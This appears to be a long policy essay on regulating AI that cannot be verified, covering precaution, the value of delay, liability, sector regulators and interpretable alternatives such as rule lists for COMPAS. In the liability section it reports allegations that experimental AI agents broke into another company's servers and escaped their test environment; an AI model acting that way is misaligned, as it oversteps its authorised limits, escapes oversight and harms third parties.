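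The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers this by narrowing the principle. *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only if decision-makers have little reliable information about probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must also have outcomes that decision-makers could not accept, and the threats must be realistic enough to exclude merely imagined scenarios.

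A bail score does not meet these conditions, because courts can estimate its error rates and its mistakes, though serious for the people concerned, do not threaten society as a whole. Frontier AI fits some of them well, because nobody has reliable failure rates for it and the possible outcomes include mass deaths. People disagree mostly about the gains. Someone who thinks life without more capable AI would be perfectly tolerable can accept Gardiner's argument for restriction, but a person who expects AI to cure common diseases cares a great deal about those gains and may consider the present death rate an unacceptable outcome in itself.

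Daniel Steel, another philosopher, keeps the principle broad but restricts the precautions it can justify. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) requires consistency, meaning that the version of the principle used to support a precaution must not also count against it. If a speculative chain of events is enough to justify halting AI development, an equally speculative one is enough to condemn the halt. A regulator can avoid ruling out both options by requiring better evidence of the threat, until the principle supports one option and no longer forbids it. Steel also requires efficiency, meaning that the regulator should choose the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test. If limiting access to a model would prevent the same harm as withdrawing it, the regulator should limit access.

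These repairs answer Sunstein's charge of paralysis, but the regulator still needs some estimate of each option's risks. They also give little guidance on how long a precaution should last, which depends on what the regulator expects to learn.

### How much waiting is worth

The system discussed earlier brings benefit B if it is safe and does harm H if it is not. Suppose the harm is irreversible and p, the probability that the system is unsafe, is small enough that deploying it today has a positive expected value, (1 − p)B − pH. The regulator could still wait for one period, perhaps a year.

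Waiting multiplies the value of whatever follows by a discount factor d, slightly below 1, because the benefits arrive later. With probability q, the wait reveals the truth, and the regulator then approves the system only if it is safe. Otherwise the regulator has learned nothing and, since the gamble still looks favourable, approves the system anyway. The expected value of waiting is

d[(1 − p)B − (1 − q)pH]

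This is greater than the value of deploying now when

pH[1 − d(1 − q)] > (1 − d)(1 − p)B

The left side is the reduction in expected harm, and the right side is the expected benefit lost to delay. The table uses illustrative numbers: a 1% chance of harm (p = 0.01) and a 5% loss of value for each period of delay (d = 0.95). The last column is for a regulator who keeps waiting until the truth is known.

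| Chance that one period of waiting reveals the truth (q) | Waiting is better once the harm exceeds | Expected benefit that remains if the regulator waits for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 5 times the benefit | 95% |
| 50% | About 9 times | 90% |
| 10% | About 34 times | 66% |
| 1% | About 83 times | 16% |
| 0 | Never | None |

If q is zero, the regulator learns nothing by waiting and only postpones the same gamble. When the harm is more than 99 times the benefit, the regulator should refuse that gamble, and waiting is no better than refusing. If there is some chance of learning, waiting is better than either refusing permanently or deploying a system that looks like a bad bet today.

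A regulator does not know p, and the table would change with it. But the ratio of expected harm to expected benefit above which waiting is better is the same for any p. With the same discount factor and q at 10%, waiting is better whenever the expected harm, pH, is more than about 34% of the expected benefit, (1 − p)B. With q at 100%, the threshold is 5%.

Delay is therefore useful only to the extent that regulators learn something from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked what the extra time in a slowdown would be for, and the answer largely determines q. Regulators would learn little about whether a model has a hidden objective from a year of the same behavioural tests, but they might learn more if outside researchers spent that year examining the model's internals.

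The model overstates the value of waiting in one respect, because it assumes that research always gives the correct answer. If a year of research can wrongly clear a dangerous system, waiting is worth less. The model also assumes that nobody learns anything from using the system, and economists who have built fuller models disagree about this.

### Does society learn by waiting or by using?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that improves faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy, but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. In the model, people learn about this risk only as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes a later disaster less likely, so adoption should start slowly and accelerate later.

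In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance that it is disastrous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot abandon it after a disaster, and the damage is one to five times their output. On these assumptions, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

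In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if its misuse could do large damage. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the possible damage grows faster too. Faster improvement also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay at the start sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, a technology that improves faster should be adopted faster.

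Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If regulators cannot set such taxes, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it looks safer. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their parameters are highly uncertain.

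Gans changes the assumption about learning so that harms show up only when people use the technology, and wider use reveals them sooner. Suppose a system brings 1 unit of benefit per period and, if it is harmful, does 20 units of damage. A regulator who thinks there is a 7% chance of harm expects to lose 0.4 units in the first period. But full use reveals whether the system is harmful, and the regulator can stop it if it is. With a discount factor of 0.95, the 93% chance of a safe second period is worth about 0.88, so trying the system is better than refusing it. If the regulator cannot stop it, the expected loss over the two periods is 0.78.

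When use is irreversible, a regulator who expects the technology to be beneficial should slow down, while one who is mildly pessimistic may still allow some use to learn from it. Gans points out that laboratory tests reveal direct effects but can miss how people adapt. For example, an AI tutor might discourage students at first but help them once schools have changed how they teach, and no test before release would show whether this will happen.

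Frontier AI can cause both reversible and irreversible harm. If people use a hosted model for fraud, the developer can observe some of it and restrict access, so a limited release is informative and mostly reversible. But nobody can recall an engineered pathogen or a stolen copy of a model. A hidden objective is even harder to deal with, because a small release may reveal no more than laboratory tests did. Anyone arguing for learning through use therefore has to specify which harm they mean. Gans's argument is strongest for ordinary harms such as fraud.

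In Charles Jones's growth model, which Acemoglu and Lensman summarise, AI raises economic growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. Whether people should use it depends heavily on how risk-averse they are and on whether the wellbeing that consumption can bring has an upper limit. If it does, even endless growth is worth only a finite amount, and a large enough chance of extinction outweighs it.

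All of this assumes that regulators receive the available evidence. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) start from the problem that developers know most about a technology's harms but often want to develop it further than regulators do, so they have little reason to report honestly. They look for the policy that does best in the worst case, whatever the learning process turns out to be, and arrive at a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation. This policy fits the case for affirmative safety, because a default limit gives developers a reason to produce evidence for lifting it.

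### When liability can replace proof

A state can also let developers go ahead and make them pay for any harm they cause. In principle, this solves the problem that Acemoglu and Lensman describe, since a company that expects to pay for all the damage has reason to take it into account. It also spares the regulator from judging a technology that the company understands better. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows how well this might work for frontier AI.

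In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. KQED reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, involved hundreds of agents and was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, left out or removed their safeguards for testing, and missed signs that agents had already escaped the test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports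 that OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

This case is a fairly favourable test of liability, because the victim survived and noticed the attack, investigators could trace it, and the defendant is rich. Even so, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, and the lawsuit came four months later. A rule that required evidence only at the point of sale would not have prevented the attack either, because it happened before any release.

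Liability also leaves the burden of proof with the accuser. California has to prove what happened inside OpenAI, and it complains that the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A court can order a company to hand over more, but that takes time. Under affirmative safety, a developer who withheld the same material would not get approval.

What the accuser must prove depends on the legal claim. California relies on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Florida sued OpenAI earlier in 2026 on ten counts, including negligence and product liability (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). For negligence, a court decides whether the company took reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts do not have to accept an industry's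 habits as reasonable. In 1932, a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could hold an AI developer to a voluntary safety standard that most of its competitors ignore. Although the accuser must prove negligence, a developer with good records of its safety work has a better defence.

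The threat of a lawsuit is weakest against the largest harms. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets runs a one in a thousand risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is $100 million. A big enough catastrophe might also leave no working court to sue in. And compensation is a poor remedy for harm that nobody can repair. A group of State attorneys general (2026) warned of "substantial and irreparable harm" to their citizens when they wrote to OpenAI in August about the Hugging Face attack.

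Liability can therefore replace proof of safety beforehand where the harm is limited, the cause is traceable and the company can pay. Many ordinary uses of AI meet these conditions. Even then, liability may discourage innovation. Gans cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

For larger harms, liability works better as an addition to regulation. California is seeking both money and an injunction, a court order that would control how OpenAI behaves in future. A lawsuit about past harm could therefore end in a restriction on development, with a judge setting the terms instead of a specialist regulator. Kierans and colleagues suggest following the US nuclear industry, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They would offer AI developers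 a similar cap in return for certified safety practices. This would give companies a reason to accept inspection, but it would limit what they owe without limiting the damage, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge of the nuclear cap.

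## What do regulators already do when a system cannot be verified?

Lawsuits come after harm has occurred, but regulators of aircraft, medical devices, bank models and driverless cars can also act beforehand. None of them requires proof of absolute safety. They differ in how much evidence they want and in what a company must do to resume operations.

| Sector | Who must show what | If they cannot | What lifts the restriction |
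|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | The manufacturer, that a new type meets the airworthiness rules | The authority refuses a certificate, or grounds a type already flying | A corrected design that the authority has checked |
| Medical devices (US) | The manufacturer, that the device is reasonably safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on sale | The device, or the changed version of it, stays off the market | Better evidence |
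| Bank models | The bank, that its model is sound and predicts well | Limits on use, extra capital, or a return to a standard formula | A repaired model or a better recent record |
| Driverless cars (California) | The company, at each stage from testing to public service, that it is ready for the next | The state refuses or suspends a permit | Satisfying the state that the reasons for suspension no longer apply |

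### Aircraft

Aviation software must meet DO-178C, a standard that requires developers to link code to requirements and requirements to tests. Kierans and colleagues argue that this paperwork has helped innovation because authorities can audit the work and manufacturers are less uncertain about their liability. A neural network cannot pass in the same way because nobody can trace its weights to requirements.

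Aviation authorities have written separate guidance for learned components, starting with the easier cases. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency began with models that stay fixed after training and that assist a pilot or work under a pilot's supervision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats AI as a tool, not an autonomous entity, and distinguishes fixed models from those that keep learning in service. A learned component can therefore give advice where a person or another system would catch its mistakes. Neither authority has an established way to approve a learned component whose failure could by itself bring down an airliner.

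The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification with ordinary software that later proved unsafe. A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. The program relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within seconds. In October 2018, a false reading led to the crash of a Lion Air flight with 189 people on board.

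The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day and Europe the day after. The FAA at first said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but did so on March 13, once satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents.

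For those few days the authorities applied opposite burdens of proof. China and Europe treated two similar, unexplained crashes as reason enough to ground the aircraft, whereas the FAA wanted evidence of a common cause. Once the aircraft was grounded, Boeing had to show every authority that it was safe. The FAA lifted its order after 20 months, in November 2020, when Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and to act only once per event. The FAA also required new pilot training and a test flight for each stored aircraft. This was possible because investigators could identify the fault and engineers could check that the new design did not have it.

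### Medical devices that change after approval

Makers of AI medical devices often want to retrain their models after the devices go on sale. Under US rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so a company that retrains its model every few months could need a new submission each time.

In 2022, Congress approved an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. In its original application, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will retrain and test the model, what scores the new version must reach and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. If a retrained version misses the required scores, the manufacturer does not release it, and hospitals keep using the previous one.

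Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining for a new brand of scanner, as long as the software still finds as many strokes on a fixed set of test scans. Retraining it to find tumours as well would fall outside the plan and require a new application to the regulator.

This arrangement is attractive for AI because it deals with updates in advance and includes a fallback. It depends, though, on the device having one stated use, so that the FDA and the company can agree on which measurements must not get worse. A frontier developer could make the same promise about a list of benchmarks, but the list would cover only a small part of what people do with the model.

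The FDA's ordinary standard for medical devices is also lower than people tend to assume. The agency clears most moderate-risk devices because they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, often without a new clinical trial.

### Bank models that fail their tests

Bank supervisors have dealt more directly than most with models that nobody can validate. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have people independent of a model's developers examine its logic and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. If these reviewers found serious deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or keep it under very tight constraints until the bank had fixed them. A bank that lacked the data to validate a model before using it could still go ahead if it recorded the gap, told the people relying on the results and added other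 controls to compensate.

The international Basel rules on trading losses are more exact. A bank may use its own model to estimate how much it could lose in a day, and the estimate helps determine how much capital it must hold. Losses should exceed the estimate on only one day in 100, so a correct model should have about 2.5 such days, called exceptions, in a year of 250 trading days. Under a test introduced in 1996, up to four exceptions bring no penalty. Five to nine usually mean that the bank must hold more capital, and ten or more lead the supervisor to presume that the model is wrong. If exceptions are independent, a correct model has about an 11% chance of having five or more in a year and a 0.03% chance of having ten or more.

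Newer Basel standards, which countries have adopted at different speeds, add a required fallback. If a trading desk has more than 12 exceptions at this level in a year, it must calculate its capital with a standard formula until its record improves.

This rule comes closer than any other in these four sectors to making a company replace an advanced system with a simpler one. It works because market results test the model every day, a single failure costs money rather than lives, and the simpler formula already exists. The rule also tests a modest claim, since a bank can check a failure rate of 1% within a year or so but not a rate of one in a billion.

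### Driverless cars and the loss of Cruise's permit

US federal law does not require anyone to approve a driverless car before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the safety standards, and the federal regulator has to find a defect or a breach of the standards before it can order a recall. California also requires companies to get separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to serve the public.

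On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

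Cruise recalled 950 cars and corrected the software within weeks, but the department did not reinstate its driverless permits. It had set no end date for the suspension and no list of tests for Cruise to pass, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A repair was enough to return the 737 MAX to service, but in Cruise's case the regulator also needed reason to trust what the company told it. This matters for frontier AI because nearly all the evidence about a model comes from its developer.

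### What the European Union can stop

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI systems with risky uses separately from general-purpose models. An AI system for hiring, credit scoring or policing, for example, counts as high-risk. Its provider must test it, document it and arrange for human oversight before selling it, though for most high-risk uses providers assess their own compliance. National authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. The providers' duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

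The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply.

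This power lets the Commission stop a frontier model, but the Commission has to find grounds for using it, because providers don't need approval before release. Skipping the required evaluations would be grounds, but completing them with an inconclusive result might not be.

The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, goes further in its wording. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing it. The code therefore covers development as well as sale and puts the burden on the developer, but it lets the developer define "acceptable".

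Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt that AI companies define acceptable risk tightly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they compared the published safety policies of 12 companies with 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on specifying how much risk it would accept. For major steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider". Several measured their risk relative to competitors', which would let standards fall across the whole industry.

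The companies have had time to revise these policies since, and low scores partly reflect demanding criteria that came from the assessors' own organisation. The scores also measure what companies have promised in writing rather than what they do. But a regulator needs written promises if it wants to hold a company to its own policy.

### What the US government can stop

The clearest American requirement to stop using an unverified system applies to the government's own agencies. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing systems before use, assessing their likely effects, continuing to monitor them and giving people a way to appeal. An agency must stop using any high-impact system that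 does not comply.

The order has large exceptions. It excludes national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would interfere with critical operations. Each agency also judges its own compliance. Still, the default is what advocates of affirmative safety want, because an agency must stop using a system if a required test is missing, even if nobody has shown that the system has done harm.

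For private companies, the nearest equivalent is voluntary guidance. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, recommends that development and deployment "cease in a safe manner" when an AI system presents unacceptable risks, until those risks can be sufficiently managed. Its examples include severe harm that is already happening and catastrophic risks. The framework does not specify how much evidence of a catastrophic risk should be enough to stop work. It could still matter in a negligence case, like the other voluntary standards discussed earlier.

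In June 2026, the government used export law to issue an order that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The law firm Mayer Brown calls the step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The government justified the order partly by the danger that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

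The order took effect three days after the models' release, far faster than any of the sector regulators had acted. But the government sent it without warning in a secret letter, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and had published no standard that Anthropic could have met beforehand. Anthropic then negotiated to have the controls lifted. On June 26, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

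Export law also fits the problem badly. It applied because foreigners could use the models, so it would not have covered an equally dangerous model that only Americans could use. The government sometimes relies on voluntary requests instead of legal power. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Mayer Brown describes a developer agreeing to such a request as a short-term step.

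### What California dropped

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given the state the power to stop a frontier model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
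| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down completely | No such requirement |
| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit | No compulsory audit |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | For violations causing serious harm, 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

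Seth and Sankarapu conclude that SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk in its predecessor, SB 1047, but dropped the means of checking them. They list civil penalties among the things dropped, which is not quite right. Stelling and colleagues point out that SB 53 has fines of up to $1 million, though it is legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework. SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines. If the computing for a training run cost $1 billion, a first violation that caused serious harm could have brought a penalty of $100 million.

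More importantly, SB 1047 would have let California argue in court that a model was too dangerous to release, whereas SB 53 lets it argue that a company departed from its own document. If a company promises little in that document, the state has few commitments to enforce.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. There is also a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, since legislators do not yet know which safety practices work, and published frameworks and incident reports should help them find out. That would justify SB 53 as a first step, but the law gives California little power to stop a dangerous release in the meantime.

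### The White House Accord

In September 2026, the federal government got six companies to promise the outside audits that California had given up. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check the controls, and an independent external auditor should assess whether they work. An independent board committee should receive the results and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

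The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It originally had no dates, but the White House announced some on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company also "will aim" to hold the board committee's first review by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

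The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards, which the companies will write themselves. None of the four layers requires a company to withhold a model while it fixes a problem. The auditors will also face the audit gap described earlier unless the companies let them examine the models' internals.

Japan's nuclear industry is a warning about such arrangements. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the industry's governance that found formal compliance procedures coexisting with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An audit can prevent such overlooking only if the auditor is free to report bad news and someone has to act on it.

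### Weapons

Weapons are an obvious candidate for refusing unverified AI, because mistakes can kill people. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Mary Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, proposes barring generative AI, including language models, from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon. The ban would last until developers can reliably predict the models' hallucinations (fabricated output) and have real-world testing facilities.

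Cummings argues that a model that sometimes invents facts adds uncertainty to targeting decisions, which already involve too much. Drones perform well at basic skills, such as balanced flight, and at following rules, such as staying inside a set area, but choosing a target can require harder judgement. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed an Iraqi plant that had a sign outside, in English, identifying it as a baby milk factory. The United States said that the sign was a ruse and that the plant made biological weapons, and people still dispute whether the plant was a legitimate target. A commander deciding whether to bomb such a plant has to weigh its history, the possibility that it has been converted and the possibility of deception, all under time pressure.

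Some of her evidence is outdated. She cites studies in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, made successful plans only about 12% of the time and hallucinated in 58% of legal analyses. Current models plan far better. But her condition for ending the ban concerns predictability, and a lower average error rate does not satisfy it, because if a model misidentified one target in a hundred, its operators would still not know which one.

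Defenders of military AI can reply that soldiers also misidentify targets unpredictably, so the fair test is whether soldiers or AI systems make fewer fatal mistakes. That reply is strong where both have been measured under realistic conditions, but such measurements are scarce. For this reason, Cummings called for physical test ranges and shared evaluation methods in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (February 2026), and warned against relying on simulation alone. AI mistakes also differ in scale from a soldier's, because one flaw in a model could affect every weapon that uses it at once.

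No international rule imposes such a ban. A UN group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign group, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on the UN group's text. At the Geneva conference that followed, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports. The conference ended on November 21 with a pledge to hold further talks on developing rules within two years, but left open whether any rules would be legally binding.

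### How far the older sectors are a guide

The successful restrictions in older industries depended on someone being able to describe the system's job. An airliner carries passengers between airports, and a stroke detector reads scans. A frontier model has no fixed job, and Ziosi and colleagues add that its capabilities vary with how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Without a defined job there is no agreed pass mark, which both the FDA's change plans and the Basel exception test require.

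Older industries also learned from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that frontier AI may not allow this, because some of its possible harms are global or irreversible and its capabilities can improve faster than safeguards. Grounding the 737 MAX after its second crash prevented a third, but restricting an AI system after it had contributed to an engineered pandemic might be too late. Generative AI also skipped the slow early stages in which engineers usually discover a technology's limits. Carchidi reports Cummings's observation that drones had 30 years of sustained military research and development before they spread, while generative AI had none.

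Narrow systems surprise people too, so the contrast is easy to exaggerate. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals, and a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. The remote staff who help the cars appear to have been overwhelmed, and the company suspended service for the day. Although everyone knew what the cars were for, they failed in a situation that Waymo had not adequately prepared for. Stopping was at least a fairly safe way to fail, but an AI agent halfway through changing a hospital's computer systems has no obvious equivalent.

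Researchers disagree about how much AI regulators can reuse older regulatory methods. Kierans and colleagues describe one group of researchers who would apply corporate safety controls to AI almost unchanged, but they themselves prefer to match the legal tool to the type of harm. Other researchers have found that hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices reveal problems in machine learning, but work only if monitoring continues after release.

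Sector regulators can handle many uses of frontier AI reasonably well because the product has a defined job, even if the model inside it does not. If a company builds a frontier model into a stroke detector, the FDA can test the detector on scans. If a bank uses one to estimate losses, supervisors can count how often actual losses exceed the estimate. However, no sector regulator is responsible for a model that helps someone make a weapon, or for agents that attack another company while their developer is still testing them. The powers that might apply are the European Commission's, which are four months old, and those under an American export law written for other purposes.

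## Are there simpler systems good enough to fall back on?

Bank supervisors can make a trading desk go back to a standard formula because the formula already exists and works tolerably well. Other regulators can do the same only where they have a similar fallback. They often do when the task is to make predictions from a table of data, where each row is a person or a loan and each column is a meaningful fact such as age or income.

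### The argument for interpretable models

On tables of meaningful facts, neural networks often predict no better than a short list of rules or logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth, at least for this kind of data, that a complicated model must predict better than a simple one.

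Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. The algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. But when the team could read a model, they found errors in the data and in their assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

A common compromise is to keep the black box and build a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that an explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. If it always matched, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. She also describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable" in the image, which refers to the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's body.

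She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Like affirmative safety, this rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that no such interpretable model exists rather than that the black box meets a fixed safety limit. A black-box bail model that was wrong a third of the time could pass if no interpretable model did as well.

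It is hard to prove that something does not exist, and a company with a black box to sell has every reason to search badly. Mathematics can help a little. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a group that included Rudin, built a program called CORELS that finds the best possible list of if-then rules. It looks for the list that minimises

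share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of adding a rule. At λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to correct at least half a percent of the cases to earn its place. CORELS does not need to try every list. For each partial list, it calculates a limit on how good any longer version could be, and if that limit is worse than the best list found so far, it discards all the longer versions at once. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list built from the same conditions scores better on the training data.

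A company could use such a proof to show that no short rule list matches its black box, but the proof would not cover points tables, decision trees or any other kind of interpretable model. An honest search has to try several kinds, and a regulator can't choose one as the standard comparison. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably indicate which would perform best.

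Rudin also offers a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This looks easier to enforce, because a regulator can check a reported figure, and it lets the court or hospital decide whether the black box's extra accuracy is worth having. She concedes that applying the stronger rule too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help people.

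### COMPAS and its three-rule rival

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its owner, equivant, keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores and later criminal records for people in Broward County, Florida, and researchers have used the data to test rivals ever since. From 6,907 of these records, CORELS produced the following model:

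1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues ran the program ten times, each time holding back about 690 people for testing, and got nearly the same list every time. On average, the lists were right for 66.5% of the people held back and COMPAS for 66.0%. That is a difference of three or four people in 690, so the two were about equally accurate. Neither result is impressive, because about 46% of the people in the data were charged with a new crime within two years, and predicting that nobody would be charged would have been right 54% of the time.

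However, COMPAS is a poor example of a complex model. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Its tie with the rule lists mainly shows that secrecy did not make its predictions more accurate. The rule lists also matched random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and that is better evidence about complexity.

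Rudin also argues that long forms make mistakes more likely. COMPAS has more than 130 items, which staff type in. If they get each one wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Equivant replies in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the other items assess a person's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) accept in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 of the 137 items. Both counts may be right, because the published formula combines several answers into single terms such as "history of violence".

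| Items that staff must enter correctly | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 130 (the whole form) | 73% |
| 26 (the most the violence score uses) | 23% |
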